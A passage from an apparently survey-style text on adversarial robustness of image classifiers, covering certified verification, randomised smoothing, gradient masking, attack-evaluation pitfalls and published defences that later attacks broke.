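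which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). No larger radius is possible without knowing more about *f*.

Nobody can compute *p*_A exactly for a neural network, so the verifier estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 100,000 more to calculate a lower confidence bound on its probability. If the bound was one half or lower, the procedure abstained. They limited the chance of returning a radius within which *g* was not robust to 0.1% for each picture. Over 10,000 test pictures, that allows up to 10 wrong certificates on average.

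The sample size also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label. More noise raises this limit but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%, and 12% at radius 3.0, with a clean accuracy of 44%. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies a ball in ℓ2 distance, but attacks are more commonly limited in ℓ∞ distance. An attacker who may change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8/255 can move the picture an ℓ2 distance of up to √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A certificate at radius 0.5 doesn't cover most of those changes. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), some researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify regions of other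 shapes, and others have published negative results about smoothing.

The program that people run also differs from *g*, because it uses a limited number of noisy copies and abstains when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker may find a change inside the certified radius that nearly ties the top two labels. The program then abstains most of the time, although *g* would still be right.

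### How close attack and proof can come

On some networks the two bounds almost meet. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that uses intervals for the inner layers and tighter linear bounds for the output. At 8/255, the model correctly classifies 32.64% of test images under the leaderboard's attacks, and 32.24% are proven robust. Only the 0.4% in between, about 40 of 10,000 images, is undecided, so better attacks could lower the score by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the model classifies just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, while the top models on the same leaderboard classify over 70% correctly under attack.

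The gap can be very large for networks that weren't trained to be certified. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks, integer programming and linear relaxations on small MNIST networks. The three networks below have the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each. The figures are bounds on worst-case error.

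| Training method | Pixel limit (scale 0 to 1) | Found by gradient attack | Range from integer programming | Upper bound, best relaxation | Upper bound, fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With linear relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% (exact) | 17.24% | 18.32% |

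For the adversarially trained network, the attack gives a lower bound of 15.86% on the error, and the fast relaxation gives an upper bound of 71.34%. Integer programming narrows this range to between 16.25% and 34.37%, but the solver reached its one-hour limit on some images and left them undecided.

Salman and colleagues tested whether the relaxations were loose because earlier researchers had solved them only approximately. Using more than 22 years of processor time, they computed the best bound that any method relaxing each layer separately can give. It was tighter than the fast version's bound but still far from the attack results, and faster solvers cannot get a tighter bound from this family of methods.

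The last row shows the effect of training a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. The integer-programming solver finished on every picture, and even the fast relaxation came within 4 points of the exact error. Certified accuracy therefore depends on how easy a network is to analyse as well as on how robust it is.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced AD-CERT, a method that first trains a "teacher" network adversarially. A "student" network of the same design then learns to match the teacher's outputs on clean images when given attacked versions of those images, while an interval-bound term keeps the student easy to verify. The table compares AD-CERT with two older methods on CIFAR-10. The MTL-IBP figures come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that tuned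 existing methods more systematically. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks.

| ℓ∞ limit | Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | – | 64.41% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | – | 35.41% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

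AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison at 2/255, and SortNet has the highest at 8/255. SortNet does not use ReLUs. Its design ensures that no score can change by more than the largest change to the input, so a margin above twice the limit proves that no allowed change can alter the prediction. SortNet is much less competitive at 2/255, where its certified accuracy is 56.94%.

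Results under ℓ2 limits are not comparable with these. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 70.1% at radius 0.25 and 56.7% at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 85.4%. Their method combines random noise with layers that limit how quickly the scores can change. Their comparison with other methods is harder to interpret at larger radii, because it includes certified pictures for several smoothing methods at radius 1.0 and σ = 0.25. With 100,000 samples, the formula of Cohen and colleagues can only certify radii up to about 0.95 at that noise level. Those methods may have used more samples or a different certificate.

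Small differences between the ℓ∞ methods also deserve caution. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically for good training settings for several existing methods. At 2/255, better settings raised SABR's clean and certified accuracy by more than a percentage point each, which is more than AD-CERT's lead over its nearest competitor.

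They also found that developers commonly choose their settings based on results on the test pictures. Every method they tested did worse when they chose the settings on separate pictures instead. The proofs for the individual test pictures remain correct, but the certified share is not a reliable estimate for new pictures, because the developers picked settings that happened to suit the test pictures.

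### Why a CLEVER score is not a certificate

CLEVER, the sampling-based estimate mentioned earlier, is easy to mistake for a certificate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for networks too large to verify. It relies on the fact that if a picture has margin *m*, and the margin can fall by at most *L* for each unit of change to the picture, then no change smaller than *m*/*L* can alter the label. *L* is the local Lipschitz constant, the margin's steepest slope near the picture.

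Nobody can compute *L* for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. The program measures the slope at 1,024 random points near the picture, keeps the steepest, and repeats this 500 times. It then fits a statistical curve for extreme values to the 500 results and uses the curve's upper end as *L*.

If the random points miss the steepest places, *L* comes out too low and the score too high. For example, a picture with margin 2 and a true steepest slope of 10 is safe up to a distance of 0.2. If the estimate from sampling is only 4, the score is 0.5, but a change of 0.3 might still fool the model. The score is therefore not a lower bound on the smallest harmful change. It is not an upper bound either, because the method never produces an altered picture that the model mislabels.

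Weng and colleagues' results include such overestimates. For the ImageNet network Inception-v3, 15% to 25% of pictures had an ℓ2 score that exceeded the size of a change already known to fool the network, depending on which wrong label the attack aimed for. On two other networks, this happened for at most 4% of pictures. Weng and colleagues noted that the excess was usually small.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, described a much worse failure. If each input number is rounded to one of 255 levels per unit before it reaches a fragile network, the network works almost as before and is just as easy to fool. But its output is now flat between jumps, so the slope at a random point is almost always zero, and CLEVER's score is extremely high. This is a case of gradient masking, which also defeats many attacks because it makes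 a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial inputs.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method samples many points and so will probably escape a small region of masked gradients. The method also uses the raw scores, which avoids a rounding problem in the final layer, but the paper concedes that a rounding step like Goodfellow's remains a concern. Weng and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the score: if it is far below the smallest change any attack has found, a stronger attack may exist.

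### Whether certificates age

A sound deterministic certificate covers every version of the picture in the perturbation set, including those that future attacks will find, so a new attack can't overturn it as it can an attack-based score. For a fixed model, test set and threat model, certified accuracy can only rise as verifiers improve. In Salman and colleagues' table, integer programming raised the certified accuracy of the same adversarially trained network from 28.66% to 65.63%.

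The guarantee holds only if the proof is sound for the program that people run, and rounding can make it unsound. Most proofs assume the network calculates with exact numbers, but computers round after each step. The earlier worked example had a margin of exactly 1 for every positive *x*. In the common 32-bit number format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so at that value of *x* a computer would calculate a margin of 0. Image networks rarely handle numbers that large, but a proven margin of one ten-millionth could disappear in the same way. Rounding also depends on the order in which a processor adds numbers, so results may differ between two machines.

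The verifier can also make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues list floating-point arithmetic as one of the choices that made Reluplex fast enough to use. A verifier can guard against these errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and it can also allow for rounding in the network it examines, but these steps make it somewhat slower and its bounds somewhat looser.

A verifier may also contain a programming mistake, such as a wrong sign or a missing case, and so certify pictures that are not robust. Attacks can expose such mistakes, since a single valid adversarial input for a "certified" picture reveals a fault. A failed attack does not prove the verifier correct, because the attack may have been too weak to find such an input.

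In other cases the proof is correct but does not apply. A certificate for changes of up to 8 levels does not cover a rotated picture, a sticker on a road sign, or a change of 9 levels. It also covers only one model, so a developer who retrains the network or changes how its input pictures are resized needs new proofs.

The correct label is known in a test but not when the model is used on new pictures. The verifier can then prove only that the model's answer stays the same for all small changes to the picture it receives, and that answer may be wrong. An attacker who ignores the limit on changes could alter a picture so heavily that the model misclassifies it and every slight variation of it, and the verifier could then correctly certify the wrong answer.

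### The case for and against certification

Supporters of certification want to end what Cohen and colleagues call the "cat-and-mouse game" between defences and attacks. Li and colleagues stress that a certificate holds against any future attack within its limits. This matters most where a single failure would be very damaging and an attacker has time to look for one. The aircraft networks are a good example because they are small, they take only a few physical quantities as inputs, and engineers can state exactly what they must never do.

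The main objection is that obtaining the guarantee lowers accuracy too much. At 8/255, the AD-CERT student has a clean accuracy of 53.69%, compared with 73.55% for its adversarially trained teacher. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is also lower, at 36.69% compared with 41.99%. If AutoAttack's estimate for the teacher is nearly right, then training for a provable guarantee has produced a less robust model.

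Scale is a second difficulty. The ℓ∞ results above come from small networks on thumbnail-sized images, and complete verification is slow even there. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. They also conclude that progress at larger perturbation limits has stalled. At 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy in 2026 was less than 4 percentage points above that of Gowal and colleagues, who used plain interval bounds in 2018. For language models, researchers have not agreed on a perturbation set to certify.

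Poor tuning has made the drawbacks of certified training look larger than they are. Kaulen and colleagues improved the clean accuracy of CROWN-IBP at 2/255 by nearly 6 points over the best published results. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut verification time for MTL-IBP from 1,311 hours to 208 without changing how the methods compared. Progress has also been faster at small perturbation limits. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, AD-CERT certifies 28.19% of images at 1/255, against 19.82% for plain interval training, and its clean accuracy is 13 points higher. Randomised smoothing avoids the limit on network size, but its ℓ2 guarantees are probabilistic and each one requires many runs of the network.

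These improvements do not remove the trade-off at 8/255. It is still disputed how much of an adversarially trained model's unproven robustness is real, though there is some reason to think that much of it is. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the model from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper, close to the 45.8% they reported. Proofs do almost nothing to settle this for larger networks. When Melis and colleagues tried to verify their adversarially trained teachers, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. Nearly every picture that survives the attack on such a model is undecided, so confidence in the model's score depends on how likely the attack is to have missed something.

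## Why attacks miss adversarial inputs that exist

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the model's gradient to search for a change to the image that causes a misclassification. They miss adversarial inputs when the tester sets up the search badly or when the gradient gives no useful direction. The measured robust accuracy is then still a valid upper bound, but it may be far above the true robust accuracy.

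### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes a picture in many small steps. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The attack runs the model on the current version *x*ᵗ of the input and computes the loss *L*. It then computes the gradient by working backwards through the network, and moves every number in the input by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. If a number has passed the limit, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed value.

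Suppose a colour value is 100, the attack can change it by at most 8 levels, and the step size is 3. If the attack starts at 101 and the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 104, then 107, then 110, which the projection cuts to 108. The rule uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient moves the value as far as a large one, but a gradient of exactly zero doesn't move it.

The tester has to choose the step size, number of steps, number of starting points and loss, and a poor choice of any of them can make the attack fail. With a step size of 0.1 levels, for example, 20 steps cover at most 2 of the 8 levels. Very large steps can jump back and forth over the most damaging region. Even an attack with many steps can be weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps of PGD at each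 of seven fixed step sizes, and the loss tended to level off too low whichever size they used. A version that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls reached a higher loss on every model in this comparison.

Too few steps can also make a fragile model look robust. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated a defence that combines several deliberately diverse networks. Robust accuracy was 48% with the 10 steps its designers had used and 0% with 100. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks with a limit of 8 levels and a step size of one level generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although they mention a case that needed a million.

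The loss may have many local peaks, and an attack that climbs a low one gets stuck there. Testers therefore restart from several random points in the perturbation set and keep the best result. Carlini and colleagues describe 10 or more starting points as effective. Restarts do not help if the gradient is useless at every starting point.

Attack software can also discard an adversarial input it has already found. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last version of the picture, even when an earlier version had fooled the model and the last one did not. When they repeated one published evaluation, this happened on 23% of the pictures.

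### A loss that rounds to zero

The usual loss is cross-entropy. The network first produces a raw score, or logit, *z* for each label and then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y.$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to the picture is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y).$$

Every term in the gradient is multiplied by the probability of a wrong label. If the model is so confident that the computer stores all those probabilities as zero, the gradient is also zero.

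A simple example is a classifier with a single input number *x* and two labels. The logit for "cat" is always 2 and the logit for "dog" is 10*x*. The original input is *x* = 0, the correct label is "cat", and the attacker may change *x* by up to 0.3. Any *x* above 0.2 in that range is an adversarial input. Multiplying both logits by 1,000 doesn't change which one is larger at any *x*, so every prediction stays the same and every adversarial input remains.

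| | Original classifier | Logits × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for cat and dog at *x* = 0 | 2 and 0 | 2,000 and 0 |
| Probability of "dog" at *x* = 0 | 0.12 | About 10⁻⁸⁶⁹, stored as 0 |
| Cross-entropy gradient at *x* = 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| *x* after three cross-entropy steps of 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gradient of dog logit minus cat logit | 10 | 10,000 |
| *x* after three logit-difference steps of 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
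| Label at *x* = 0.3 | Dog | Dog |

The cross-entropy attack breaks the original classifier in three steps but never moves on the scaled one. With one input number, a random start could land above 0.2 by luck, but random noise rarely changes the label of a real picture. An attack that maximises the logit difference,

$$\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y,$$

works on both classifiers. This loss is positive exactly when the model mislabels the picture, and its gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more confident.

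Much smaller gaps between logits cause problems in the common 32-bit number format. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) calculates that a label's probability becomes zero once its logit is about 103 below the highest. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives a threshold of about 88. The threshold depends on whether the computer keeps the very smallest numbers the format can represent.

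Barron and colleagues also describe a subtler error that starts at a gap of about 16.6. Standard software rounds the correct label's probability to exactly 1, which removes that label's part of the gradient but keeps the wrong labels' parts. They studied the effect on training, but the same rounding can send an attack in the wrong direction. If raising a pixel value increases the correct label's logit by 3 and a wrong label's by 1, the attacker should lower the value. But the rounded gradient contains only the wrong label's increase, so the attack raises it. Barron and colleagues' corrected formula removes this error but doesn't help at a gap of 2,000, where the wrong labels' probabilities are too small to store.

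The problem occurs in real models. Croce and Hein used PGD to attack a published CIFAR-10 classifier. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and the attack had little effect. It was far more successful when they divided the logits by a constant. Pintor and colleagues found the same fault in the evaluation of defensive distillation, a training method that produces extremely confident networks. When they attacked the logits directly, robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%.

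The choice of loss also matters more widely. Croce and Hein ran a well-tuned PGD attack on 43 defended models and found an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the logit difference. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep cross-entropy but first rescale the logits so that the gap between the top two is always the same moderate size.

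No loss works best on every model. Even the plain logit difference can overflow or vanish if someone scales the logits far enough, so Croce and Hein divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Scaling doesn't affect this ratio, but nearly equal logits make the divisor extremely small, which can weaken the attack. Pintor and colleagues tested the loss on a defence that often produced such logits. The attack left robust accuracy at 20% with this loss and at 2% with cross-entropy.

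### Gradient masking

Large logits are one cause of gradient masking, which also inflated CLEVER's scores. Training can also cause masking unintentionally. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model trained only against a one-step attack may learn gradients that point in a direction unhelpful to the attacker near each picture. The model then resists that attack but remains vulnerable to others.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design makes the gradient less useful to attacks. They called this effect "obfuscated gradients" and found it in most of the defences they examined. They divided it into three types (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients) and gave a way to overcome each.

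*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review with accompanying test software, describes gradient masking that occurs under certain training settings in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. It also covers "imbalanced gradients", where one part of the loss overwhelms another and pushes the attack in a poor direction.

### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect because some step of the model has no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With 10 levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips one digit, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, with a sudden jump wherever a digit flips.

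Athalye and colleagues get round such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence forwards, so it always uses the model's true output. When it works backwards to compute the gradient, it replaces the blocked step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defences begin with a clean-up step *g* that changes the picture only slightly, so *g*(*x*) is close to *x*. The stand-in can then be a function that leaves its input unchanged, which gives

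$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

For thermometer encoding, BPDA replaced each jump with a gradual ramp. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to about 8 levels, it reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack. The accuracy of a version that combined the encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% of adversarial training alone. The designers had trained this version against their weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

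BPDA usually needs extra steps because each gradient is slightly wrong. Athalye and colleagues also found that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes worked much less well, and sometimes not at all, because the attack then targets a different model.

Rounding causes the same problem when developers compress a network for small devices by storing its numbers at low precision. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that gradients in heavily compressed networks seem to vanish or become erratic, which can make the networks look resistant. An attacker can often get around this by using the uncompressed version to build the altered input.

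### Stochastic gradients

When a defence makes random choices on each run, the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. Athalye and colleagues handle this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average result. If *t* is a random change that the defence makes to its input, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big],$$

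so the attacker can run the defence several times at each step and average the gradients. Changes that help only under one random choice tend to cancel out, and changes that help under most of them add up.

Athalye and colleagues applied this to stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. Its designers had tested it with an attack that took one step along one random gradient. Taking many steps and averaging 10 gradients at each reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, though Athalye and colleagues also had to fix a numerical problem that made some gradients explode.

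An attack is weaker if it samples a few random choices once and reuses them. The random padding and resizing defence mentioned earlier kept 32.8% accuracy when its designers attacked a small fixed set of resizing patterns. They had dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the altered pictures were overfitted to those patterns. Drawing new patterns at every step reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted a success only if the model was wrong on all 10 of 10 runs.

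Averaging can also help against a model that uses no randomness but whose loss changes erratically from point to point. Pintor and colleagues attacked one such model by averaging the loss over 2,000 random points around the current picture. They also ran the attack for more steps and kept the best version it found. Together, these changes lowered robust accuracy from 67% to 9%.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

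Some defences run a long calculation on each picture before classifying it, often by applying the same network repeatedly. To compute the gradient, the attack has to multiply the slopes of all the stages. Over 100 stages, the gradient shrinks to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size if each stage halves it, or grows to about 10³⁰ times that size if each stage doubles it.

Athalye and colleagues avoid the long calculation by changing the variable they search over, which is called reparameterisation. They look for a smooth function *h* whose outputs the clean-up step *g* leaves unchanged, so that *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*). The attack then searches over *z* instead of the picture, and needs only the gradient of *f*(*h*(*z*)).

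Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST, uses a generator that turns a short list of numbers *z* into a picture of a digit. It replaces each incoming picture with the closest generated one it can find. Athalye and colleagues searched over *z* and found generated pictures that were close to the originals but that the classifier mislabelled. If the defence always found the closest generated picture, it would leave these unchanged, so in principle it offers no protection. In practice, the replacement is imperfect and altered the pictures enough to make the attack fail. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of pictures, leaving a robust accuracy of 55%. That figure may reflect the difficulty of finding adversarial pictures more than robustness.

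### Search without gradients

A tester can also avoid the model's gradient entirely and estimate a direction from its outputs. SPSA, the method used by Uesato and colleagues, begins by drawing a random list *v* that contains +1 or −1 for each input number. It moves the picture a short distance δ along *v* and the same distance the opposite way, and compares the losses *J* at the two points. After doing this for *n* random lists, it averages the results:

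$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{J(x+\delta v_i) - J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i.$$

Each comparison assigns the same credit or blame to every input number, much of it wrongly. These errors tend to cancel out over many lists. The attack then takes a step and projects the picture back into the perturbation set, as PGD does.

Because δ is a finite distance, the comparison can span the flat stretches of a step-like function. It still needs a suitable loss: in the cat and dog example, cross-entropy itself rounds to zero on both sides of the starting point, so SPSA would measure no difference unless it used the logits.

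Gradient-free attacks are also slow. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries to the model. Most also need the model's scores, so a defence can block them by returning only the final label. Some attacks need only the label, but they are even slower. Randomised defences also hinder gradient-free attacks, because random variation can hide the small differences that the search relies on.

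A gradient-free attack that beats PGD is strong evidence of gradient masking, but one that does worse than PGD is much weaker evidence that there is no masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, a gradient-free attack, on classifiers that work by measuring similarity to training examples. SPSA did worse than PGD on all but one type, and the paper concludes that only that type masks its gradients. But SPSA used only 16 or 32 random perturbations per gradient estimate, so it might have done worse because it was a weak attack.

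### Attacks transferred from another model

Testers can also get around a blocked gradient with a transfer attack, which builds adversarial inputs on a stand-in model and tries them on the defended one. Any input that fools the defended model is a valid success, but a failure may only mean that the two models have different weaknesses. Running the attack for longer does not solve this, because even a perfect adversarial input for the stand-in may not fool the defended model. The guided denoiser described earlier had 75% accuracy under a transfer attack and 0% under a direct one.

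Pintor and colleagues found a similar gap for a defence that compresses each picture as a JPEG file before classifying it. Its designers had attacked the network without the compression step. In the repeated test, the designers' attack left robust accuracy at 74%. Two stronger attacks, also transferred from the undefended network, left it at 51% and 70%. Attacking the whole defence with BPDA reduced it to 1%.

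The failure was partly due to the original attack, which stops as soon as a picture barely fools the stand-in. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a stand-in as close as possible to the target, and pictures that it mislabels with high confidence. Pictures that fool several stand-ins at once are also more likely to fool the target.

Transfer attacks are useful for exposing a weak white-box attack. The adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but 67% on adversarial images made for another model. A white-box attacker can use those images too, so the model's true accuracy under white-box attack was at most 67%.

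### Checking whether the attack works

That comparison is one of many checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend. Each compares an attack with a result that any properly working attack should match or beat:

- An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one.
- A larger limit on changes should never lower the success rate.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference, or the search had not finished.
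- Gradient attacks should beat random noise, gradient-free attacks and transferred pictures, with very few exceptions on individual pictures.
- With no limit, the attack should break every picture, because the attacker can replace it with a picture of something else.

Another suggested check is to remove the defence and attack the remaining model. If the attack still fails, some other part of the model is blocking it.

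Carlini and colleagues describe their list of checks as "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence might pass every check, and some of the strongest defences fail at least one. Designers still present passed checks as evidence of robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, argues that its defence does not rely on obfuscated gradients because the attacks behave as expected when they are made stronger. This behaviour makes some kinds of masking less likely, but it would also appear if every attack missed the same adversarial inputs.

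Pintor and colleagues turned such checks into six automatic indicators, which also suggest what to repair.

| Problem | How the indicator detects it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | BPDA |
| Erratic loss | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the picture | Averaging, as in EOT |
| Discarded success | An earlier version fooled the model but the last one did not | Return the best version |
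| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The picture fools the stand-in but not the defended model | Attack the whole defence |
| Trapped search | The attack fails even with no limit | Change the loss |

The indicators gave no warning for PGD on an undefended network, which scored 0%, or on an adversarially trained one, which scored 48%. On each of six more recent defences, the unlimited attack failed on between 2 and 10 of the 10 pictures tested. Adversarial inputs exist when there is no limit, so the search must have got trapped. These failures are a reason to doubt the published scores, but they don't show how far a better attack would lower them. Pintor and colleagues stress that an evaluation with no warnings may still miss a stronger attack, just as software that passes its tests may still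 contain bugs.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded what happened at each step of an attack on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, at pixel limits of 0.1 and 0.2. Their average loss rose in nearly the same way during the attack, yet their robust accuracies at a limit of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%, respectively. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably reveal robustness.

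It is unsurprising that the loss curves are similar, because they come from attacks at a limit of 0.1, where the two networks had similar robust accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%). Still, the result shows that a curve recorded at one limit may be a poor guide to robustness at another.

Durgule's gradient measurements are more informative. They use a scale where 1 means the gradient keeps the same direction from one step to the next. At the start of the attack, the network trained at 0.1 scored 0.76 and the one trained at 0.2 scored 0.20. The network trained at 0.2 was slightly more robust even at the smaller limit, so an unsteady gradient does not by itself show how robust a model is. Durgule found that the number of steps before the model first fails separated the networks best. This is partly by definition, because the pictures that survive every step are the ones that count towards robust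 accuracy. These results come from one small network design and one set of pictures.

The planted-input test of Zimmermann and colleagues, described earlier, checks more directly whether an attack can find failures known to exist. Its result depends on how hard the planted inputs are to find. For one defence, they compared three attacks that left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As they made the planted inputs rarer, the two weaker attacks began to fail the test, while the strongest still found an input every time. Because even a good attack can fail a test that is too hard, they advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds.

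Defences that try to detect altered pictures need two versions of the test, one where the attack must find a planted input that the detector accepts and one where it must find a planted input that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The attack in the original evaluation of one such defence succeeded on only 26% and 63% of pictures in the two versions. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector succeeded on 99% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

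The test keeps most of the original network, so any masking in its inner layers remains. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new last layer to give logits of the original size, because replacing the layer could otherwise remove a fault like the one in the cat and dog example. The model's own adversarial inputs may still be harder to find than the planted ones. For four of the 13 defences, the improved attack sharply lowered robust accuracy but still failed the test because it missed too many planted inputs, so a better attack might lower those scores further.

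## Published results that later attacks overturned

Researchers have often attacked published defences harder than the designers did and found much lower robust accuracy. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Other results have lost only a few points in years of attacks, and some have barely changed.

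### Distillation, detectors and the ICLR 2018 defences

Talluri traces the contest between attackers and defenders to defensive distillation, the training method that produces extremely confident networks. Carlini and Wagner showed that this defense failed against a better-designed attack. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the test, as described earlier, robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%.

In a single 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors, which are defences that try to flag and reject altered pictures. An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no defences had faced one in 2017, compared with about a third in 2018.

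The 2018 figure comes from Athalye and colleagues, who re-tested defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Their results include the drops to 0% described earlier for thermometer encoding (from 50%) and random padding and resizing (from 32.8%). Talluri counts seven broken defences in all. Athalye and colleagues also published their own working version of each defence and the attack on it, so that other researchers could check their results.

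### Thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020

By 2020 nearly all designers of defences were running adaptive attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the scores had become reliable. They picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported all thirteen results whatever the outcome. They broke every defence, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

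| Defence | How it works | Designers' robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Each layer keeps its *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Many two-way classifiers vote | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Several networks learn to make different predictions | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | The model averages its answers over blends of the picture with other pictures | 57% | 43.9% |
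| Asymmetrical adversarial training, as a detector | A separate detector for each label can reject the classifier's answer | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, as a classifier | The label with the highest detector score wins | 55% | 37% |

The claim for error-correcting codes should have raised suspicion even without an attack. Its designers also reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn any picture uniformly grey, so a classifier choosing among ten equally common labels cannot be right more than 10% of the time.

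Most of the drop in ensemble diversity's accuracy came from running a standard attack properly. Its designers had tried several attacks, all close relatives of PGD, but ran them for only 10 small steps. Tripling PGD's step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, raising the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per picture cut it to 7%. Only the last 7 points, which brought accuracy to 0%, required an attack that did not exist when the defence came out.

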